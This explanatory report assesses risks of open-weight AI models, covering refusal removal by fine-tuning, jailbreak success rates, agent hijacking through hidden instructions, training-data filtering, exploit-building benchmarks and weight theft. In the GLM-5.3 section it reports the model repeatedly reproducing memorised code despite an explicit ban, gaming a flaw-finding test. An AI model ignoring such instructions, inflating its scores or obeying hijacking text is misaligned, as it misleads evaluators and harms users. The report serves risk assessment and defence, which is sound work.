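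The researchers admit that their comparison was uneven because they altered gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was. On the other hand, their training data was small and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

In the biology tests, the researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which stood in for what an attacker could extract from the hosted model with enough effort. This assumes that hosted safeguards don't stop a determined person. If they do stop such a person, the altered gpt-oss should be compared with what o3's safeguards let through, and publishing gpt-oss adds more risk than the study suggests. The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't have this problem, because their users can remove refusals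 too.

OpenAI tested its own model and then made its own decision, though outside groups, including METR, gave feedback. The study also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* later gave the same warning.

Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from American and Chinese companies. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability roughly matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 reached 32%.

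UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind frontier closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's simulations differ from the ones OpenAI used, but a developer repeating the gpt-oss study today would be unlikely to get zero on every test, and would have to rely much more on the argument that similar models are already available.

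### What testers found in GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses to help with attacks. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When it did answer a jailbroken request, the answer often contained less useful detail. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the technical work without stating a criminal purpose.

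In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a harsher result from the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. This result fits CAISI's ExploitBench finding better than CAISI's finding on openly malicious requests, presumably because SaferAI also set technical tasks. A single refusal rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions.

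CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it tested the model without the filters on Z.ai's service. It tested the American models with their filters on. This is a fair comparison of what the public can get from each, but it can't show whether Z.ai is worse than American companies at training models to refuse. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, and a user with a private copy could remove them.

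CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI companies as rivals, but its report acknowledges where GLM-5.2 did well, including in resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like an email and an AI agent obeys them. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it withstood repeated custom attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as closed American ones. People who download the model are less likely to remove this protection than its refusals, because it protects them.

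Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers using simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic ran the tests itself, competes with Z.ai, and sells the kind of model the comparison favours, a closed model with filters around it. The result is still believable because CAISI and SaferAI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2 a few months earlier, and Anthropic's competitors could easily check the claim by downloading GLM-5.3.

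The finding about Claude is harder to check and easier to overstate. A real attacker would look for techniques that work on Claude rather than reuse ones that work on GLM-5.3. A test with no successes also doesn't rule out risk, because even if 100 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Fasano and colleagues note that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who defend systems, and a defender also benefits from a model that doesn't refuse.

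### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead filter dangerous documents out of the training data, so that a user who removes the refusals can extract less of that knowledge.

OpenAI lightly filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It removed hazardous material, especially about biological weapons, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It hadn't halved those datasets for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues compared the two models without refusals and found that they did about equally well on biology, so halving a dataset evidently leaves enough for a large model to learn from.

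*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) described a stricter attempt from the same month that worked much better. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data performed far worse on those topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

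The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (a step is one small update to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text, or about 2,500 average-length books. Earlier protections had lasted less than a tenth as long.

The filter also removed many harmless documents, which could matter to people who want a model for biology research. The models were small, perhaps a hundredth the size of today's largest open-weight models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

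Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information along with a question, the filtered models could use it. A model with a search tool may find the same information on its own. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find and against people who wouldn't know what to look for, but it does little against experts with good reference material.

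Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a large effect by that measure. But the model's unfiltered score was 57.5 points above its predecessor's, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, although in practice a model may keep failing at the same hard tasks.

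Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking because much of the dangerous knowledge about pathogens consists of specialised facts that few people outside the field need. A developer can leave out whole topics in biology and still sell a good coding assistant. Casper and colleagues say that filtering appears to last longest when it covers an entire scientific or engineering field.

Hacking depends heavily on understanding how programs work and why they fail, which a model also needs to write and repair software. The gpt-oss tests suggest that much of the remaining skill is general persistence and good use of tools. A developer could therefore filter every hacking manual out of the training data and still produce a model that can hack, simply by training it to program well. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is consistent with this. By contrast, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities,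 a skill defenders also need.

A company with a closed model can partly avoid this choice by keeping the biology knowledge in the model and giving only vetted researchers access to it. A developer that publishes weights must either share that knowledge with everyone or withhold it from everyone, including people trying to make vaccines.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have also tried to make finished models harder to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes one well-known method. During training, software repeatedly simulates an attacker altering the model, then adjusts the weights to make the alteration less effective. The researchers reported that their safeguards held after hundreds of steps of attempted retraining.

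Outside tests have been discouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined protections of this kind and found that seemingly durable ones could fail after small changes to the test. In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues studied "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge a model has already learned, and could undo leading methods within 16 steps of further training. Unlearning may mostly hide knowledge, whereas filtering keeps the model from acquiring it. That would explain why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted further training for thousands of steps.

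Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive. A protection that raised the cost from $100 to $100,000, for example, would stop most amateurs but few governments, and it would stop amateurs only until someone paid the $100,000 and put the altered model online. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already available, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

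A developer should therefore test its safeguards against the best-equipped person who might want to publish an unprotected copy of the model, even if it worries mainly about unskilled people. The attacker in the gpt-oss study is a reasonable stand-in for that person.

### Where hosted safeguards fail

Hosted safeguards cover only what the company decides to restrict. When OpenAI studied gpt-oss, its hosted o3 refused 0.7% of the hacking tasks, so the model's refusals provided almost no protection on those tests. OpenAI considered o3's hacking ability too weak to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic now has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, but misuse also occurs in other areas, as in the surveillance and conventional weapons cases in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. Safeguards designed to detect work on pathogens won't necessarily detect a system for tracking dissidents.

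Skilled attackers have also used hosted models extensively before anyone stopped them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries about criminals who run teams of hacking agents on private copies of open-weight models. As evidence that such teams work, Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of semi-autonomous hacking and of the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. The attackers in those cases used Claude through Anthropic's hosted service. Anthropic could find them and close their accounts, but only after they had attacked real organisations.

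A company can also get its own safeguards wrong, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifier and xAI did with Grok's image editing. Users of a hosted model can't see such gaps or install a missing filter, though the owner of a downloaded model can install one.

Stricter filters can also block legitimate security work. SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because of the model's refusals, so it learned less about what the model could do. Hospital security staff who encounter the same refusals during a cyberattack may switch to an open-weight model that helps them, unless they already have trusted access.

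Customers can also weaken a closed model's refusals through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on this used such services. The provider can check the training data a customer uploads and test the altered model before making it available. It can also keep filtering the altered model's inputs and outputs, so a customer who weakens the refusals still has to get past the filters.

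## Whether closed release gives defenders a useful head start

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can give vetted security teams access before anyone else, so they can look for and fix flaws in important software while attackers still lack an equally good tool. Anthropic made the best-known attempt at this in 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues call the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own, from start to finish. Chmura (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release. The company gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing.

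The head start lasts until an open-weight model matches the closed model. Finding a flaw during that time protects users only if someone fixes it and they install the fix.

### The race as an inequality

For a single flaw, the defenders win if:

time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < capability lag + time attackers need

The left side and the capability lag are both measured from the day defenders get the closed model. Once an open-weight model matches that model, attackers still need some time to find the flaw and build an exploit, but a careful defender would assume they need almost none.

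Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model that caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks, which puts their release at about August 28, or 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Suppose defenders have a 143-day head start. They find a flaw in a browser after 30 days, take another 40 to fix it, and get the update to nearly all users within a week. They finish 66 days before the head start ends. A hospital scanner may contain the same faulty code. If its maker needs 60 days to test the fix and the hospital takes another 60 to install it, the scanner is safe only after 190 days, 47 days after the head start ends.

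The useful measure of a head start is therefore the share of dangerous flaws that defenders remove from affected products in time. The head start also depends on who gets early access. A company that received a comparable model two months after Glasswing's partners would have had a head start of about 82 days.

### How long the lag is in hacking

AISI used two kinds of test to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

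AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't match it in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did for about 20.

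GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

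GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165, though some scores rest on only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

| Who estimated the lag | Open-weight model | Closed models it resembles | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
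| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

CAISI and Epoch disagree less about GLM-5.3 than they seem to. Epoch measured the lag back from October, nearly two months after the weights came out. Measured from the release date, Epoch's comparison gives a lag of roughly four to six months, so the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are typical.

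Closed models have since moved ahead again. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch's index. AsiaOne reports that Astra completed 9 of 10 attack scenarios in a test by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 in another Irregular test, though the two sets of scenarios differed. A better closed model helps defenders find more flaws, but attackers don't need the best model to exploit a flaw that hasn't been patched.

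Cheap models also let attackers try more often. At the developers' prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek's weaker model about 70 times, though it may keep getting stuck at the same step.

### What GLM-5.3 remembered instead of finding

Some of GLM-5.3's results overstate its skill. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Those tests did not forbid using memorised code. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly banned the model from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

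Memory helps a model find a planted flaw because the model can compare the altered code with the original it saw in training. It helps much less with flaws that were already in the original, which are the ones attackers look for in real software. A high score on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that a model can find new ones. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation may distort the comparison between open and closed models less than it distorts the scores.

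The three attack scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed were a different test, in which the model had to move through simulated networks, coordinate work on several machines and recover from failed approaches.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai delayed its release by two weeks for partner testing, which lengthened the gap after Mythos Preview from 129 days to 143. Two weeks is enough to test a model's safeguards and correct some of them, but most organisations need longer to find a complicated flaw, fix it and install the fix. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

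Z.ai had also been looking for flaws itself. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of these as medium to high severity, while Axios makes the more alarming claim that more than 1,000 were critical or high severity. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for the people who maintain them, many of whom are volunteers.

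Defenders can also use the published weights without needing permission. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards kept it from using leading American models for the work.

### How many flaws defenders have fixed

Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has reviewed this ledger twice, first in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and two months later in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

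| Anthropic's ledger | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In September, about a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the ledger listed fewer than 1% of findings as fixed. Over the next two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

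These figures make the programme look worse than it is, because the count of 217 leaves out a lot of work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without entering them in the ledger. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Nobody has shown how many of those flaws Mythos found, and the October fixes came too late to count towards the head start over GLM-5.3.

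The total is also a poor denominator for the fix rate, because Anthropic had not yet made four in five of the findings public. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 4,866 findings were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. Of those and the fixed findings combined, about 4% were fixed. The ledger may also be out of date, since Anthropic didn't update it between May 22 and early September. But even with a generous correction, thousands of flaws were still open when the open-weight model arrived, and the ledger doesn't record whether users installed the fixes.

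Much of the delay arises because people have to check each report. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to read 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and decided that 19 did not describe security flaws. Anthropic puts the accuracy of its findings at 94.2%. Both figures could be right if the rejected reports described ordinary bugs, or if curl's maintainers are unusually strict or its code is unusually well tested.

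GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried doing more of the checking before sending reports to maintainers. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is about 16 per project, which a maintainer can plausibly work through.

If fixing is the slow part, a longer head start doesn't help much. At the ledger's pace between September and November, another five months would produce almost 30,000 more findings and about 38 more recorded fixes. Anthropic could probably use the time better by paying maintainers or supplying tested fixes than by searching faster.

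### How a published fix can help attackers

When a fix is published, the code change also gives attackers information about the flaw, which they can try to exploit before users receive the fix. This interval is called the patch gap. The problem is old, but exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks could have stolen files from a user's computer if the user merely visited a malicious page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours to build, and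 the fastest took 12.

Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. The first criminal to attempt this might also have to pay some of these costs. Later attempts would be far cheaper, particularly if criminals shared their tools.

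The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues find that only slightly reassuring, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

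Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week before it ships, an attacker who needs two days to build a working exploit would have one before the update 71% of the time, and an attacker who needs 12 hours would have one 93% of the time. The real gap between a fix becoming public and users running it is often longer, because developers test fixes before release and many users put off restarting their browser.

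The head start over GLM-5.3 helped with flaws whose fixes reached users before late August. The thousands of findings still with maintainers are riskier, because attackers with a capable open-weight model can study each fix once it is published, before users are protected. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. Keeping source code secret gives software some protection, but probably not for long, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work from the compiled program on Windows.

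### More flaws found, and more harm done

Developers disclosed so many critical security flaws in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

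These records include flaws that defenders find and report, even if no attacker ever uses them, so the surge alone is not evidence of harm and could mean that software is getting safer.

Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, doubling the number of flaws would double the number exploited, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures are rough because attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in October, and victims don't notice every attack. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

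VulnCheck has linked 442 of this year's recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers exploited two of them. At the general rate, attackers would have exploited about six. This is weak evidence that careful disclosure protects users, because the difference is small enough to be luck.

Even if attackers are exploiting more flaws, the cause may be closed models, older tools or the large number of flaws available. Few known cases have been traced to open-weight models.

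| Case | What is known about AI's part | Link to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG malware, Ukraine, July 2025 | The malware sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face | Established |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government, August 2026 | Attackers used open-source AI agents, according to researchers at the firm Dream | Unclear; open-source agent software can also call a closed model |
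| Flaws disclosed in "Black October" | AI probably helped find many of them | A disclosed flaw is not an attack |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | The attackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools | None shown |

Axios reported the attack on Taiwan in the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before the model's weights were public, so the attackers can't have used a downloaded copy. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was the costliest of these cases, at about $6.3 billion, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The attackers had prepared for months and used fake job interviews, an old method that doesn't require a frontier model.

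Blanco found that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence that there had been no sudden wave of destructive attacks, which would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence that there had been no quieter crimes, because a private copy of GLM-5.3 leaves no logs for a company to search. Lists of known cases will therefore overstate the share of attacks that use closed models.

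The timing of attacks could provide better evidence. If open-weight models are making attackers faster, attacks should now begin sooner after a fix becomes public than they did before late August, and the change should be largest for software with public source code. Investigators could measure this without knowing which model anyone used.

### Anthropic's warning and Saxe's answer

On September 29, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but its main finding, that GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did, agrees fairly well with Epoch's and CAISI's results.

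Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, shares the worry about open-weight models but draws almost the opposite conclusion about closed ones. Saxe argued in June that attackers who used a hosted model always risked exposure, because the provider's logs could later reveal their methods, goals and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, since a gang could run it privately on eight rented or purchased chips. Saxe expected a black market in hosting such models to develop, like those for malware and stolen passwords.

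Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restricting a closed model mostly hurts defenders, because serious attackers would avoid it anyway. Saxe wants providers to offer their models' strongest hacking abilities widely, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so AI may help them less than it helps defenders.

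Anthropic's own investigations are evidence against the idea that monitoring keeps attackers away. A group linked to Russian state espionage used Claude for much of its hacking, and criminals ran long campaigns on stolen API keys. Monitoring may still have deterred others, though no one can count them. But wider access would give thieves more accounts to steal, and Saxe's bargain works only if the provider catches them before they do damage.

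Anthropic's approach gives a few defenders a head start, while Saxe's would help far more defenders fix vulnerabilities sooner. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so wider access would help most if people used the models to write and test fixes. Saxe also wants defenders to use AI on basic weaknesses, such as administrator pages open to the internet, missing two-factor authentication and outdated software, which organisations can correct without waiting for a maintainer.

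Saxe also wants American labs to publish stronger weights, even though this would help some attackers. Saxe thinks the greater danger is that servers across democratic countries will run commands chosen by models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. That argument is about who builds open-weight models, and it is no reason to expect American ones to be less useful to criminals.

An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from attackers an "unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments focus on securing their own systems and those of companies, on the assumption that everyone will eventually have access to a model like Mythos. Even if everyone will, it matters whether that takes five months or two years, because securing those systems takes time.

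### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a sudden break. Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities and had been public for over a month without visible disaster. Lambert took this to mean that people who had predicted disaster were wrong.

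By October 30, Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely upholds the claim, but Lambert admits to being nervous about it and to not being a security expert. To Lambert, "fine" now seems like the wrong word for an expensive and unstable period in which the software industry has to change how it works. Lambert also gives more credit to people who predicted instability but not collapse, and distinguishes them from those who called a leak of Mythos "an actual disaster".

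Lambert's comparison is incomplete because defenders had already been using Mythos for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 was released. An open release of Mythos in April would have come before anyone had searched software for vulnerabilities with such a tool. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release could therefore mean that the head start worked.

How much this objection matters depends on how much defenders fixed. If they removed most of the dangerous flaws by late August, GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to what an open Mythos would have done. If they fixed as little as the public ledger suggests, software in August was nearly as exposed as in April, and Lambert's comparison is fair. Anthropic would have trouble arguing both that the world needed the head start and that the small number of recorded fixes doesn't matter. It could settle how much was fixed by publishing its partners' total fixes, with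 dates.

Lambert's point that attackers still have work to do after finding a flaw is stronger. In Epoch's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 produced a page that could steal files, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it, use the stolen files and avoid arrest. AI can help with some of those steps, but not all. Attackers may also need months to build a business around a new tool, so a calm September and a worse October are too short a record to settle the question.

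### Applying the marginal-risk test

Under the framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, an assessor first names a specific threat and describes the risk and defences that exist without the open model. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain. For GLM-5.3, the result depends on which threat is being assessed.

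The added risk looks largest for attacks that exploit the patch gap. Before GLM-5.3, an attacker needed rare expertise or access to a restricted model, and afterwards about $1,000 per attack was enough once the preparation was done. Epoch didn't report the same test on earlier open-weight models, so some of this ability may have been available sooner. However, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks, which suggests that it wasn't, at least not reliably. Defenders can reduce this risk by shipping fixes faster, which is much easier for large browser makers than for makers of hospital equipment.

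GLM-5.3 probably adds less to people's ability to find new flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. The security company Aisle, which sells a competing product, said its tools beat Mythos in several tests. The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are consistent with this, if most of them are flaws that somebody else had already reported. GLM-5.3's reliance on memorised code is another reason its scores on planted flaws may overstate its ability to find new ones.

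For whole intrusions, the closest existing alternative to GLM-5.3 is a closed model used through a stolen or fake account. Attackers have done this successfully, so GLM-5.3 mainly adds privacy and removes the risk that someone will close the account. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios, which doesn't suggest that it can replace a skilled team. AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders, so success in them would overstate what a model could do against a well-protected company.

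On this evidence, GLM-5.3 made some attacks cheaper and harder to trace, but nobody has yet shown that it caused measurable harm. The lower cost and the difficulty of tracing will matter far more if patch-gap attacks become common.

The same test applies to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Even if defenders had fixed nothing, keeping the weights private would have delayed attacks with a freely available model of that strength by 143 days. That delay has some value in itself, because a company hit by ransomware in September instead of April has had five more months of normal business. The benefit ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and only the fixes defenders had made by then gave lasting protection.

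## Theft, copying and tampering

The developer of a closed model has to keep its weights file secret while loading it onto thousands of machines that answer questions from the public. If someone copies the file, the developer can't vet the copy's users or close their accounts. A rival can also reproduce part of the model's ability by collecting its answers, without copying the file. People who download open weights have to trust a file that somebody else made.

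### How someone could steal the weights

An intruder who reaches the servers that hold a model's weights still has to copy the weights out, and their size makes that slow. A server that generates 1,000 tokens per second sends out about 4 kilobytes of text per second. At that rate, copying 1.6 terabytes of weights, about the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open at full precision, would take almost 13 years. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a theft would take longer and be easier to notice.

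This defence weakens as a model becomes more popular. A company with 10,000 such servers sends out 40 megabytes of text per second. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about 46 days to copy them all, or two weeks if they first compressed them as much as Meta compressed the smaller version of Muse Spark Open.

Employees may already have access that outsiders lack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate among the threats, along with break-ins and attacks through suppliers. Companies can require a second person to approve anyone copying weights, but this works only if the weights stay in controlled places. *Security*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expects labs to confine weights to data centres.

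Amazon and Google hold copies of Claude so they can sell access to it, which means Anthropic has to rely on their security as well as its own. Weights shared with outsiders have leaked before. In 2023, Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

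### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the most widely used scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
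| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, with the theft as a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

Engineers are still working out what the top security level, SL5, requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a first version of detailed requirements and assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

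The FAR.AI speaker notes that the leading labs don't publish their security levels, and can offer only an estimate. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections should stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that target it specifically and sophisticated insiders. That is close to level 3 but falls short against the best-placed insiders. Anthropic may have improved its security since then, but its models have also become much more valuable to thieves.

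### The recorder at OpenAI

US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and concluded it had been there for about two days. Authorities arrested the engineer on October 9 and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

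OpenAI has seen no sign that anyone improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The engineer accused of hiding the device has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial will start on January 20, 2027.

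A judge agreed on November 24 to release the defendant on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation is complete.

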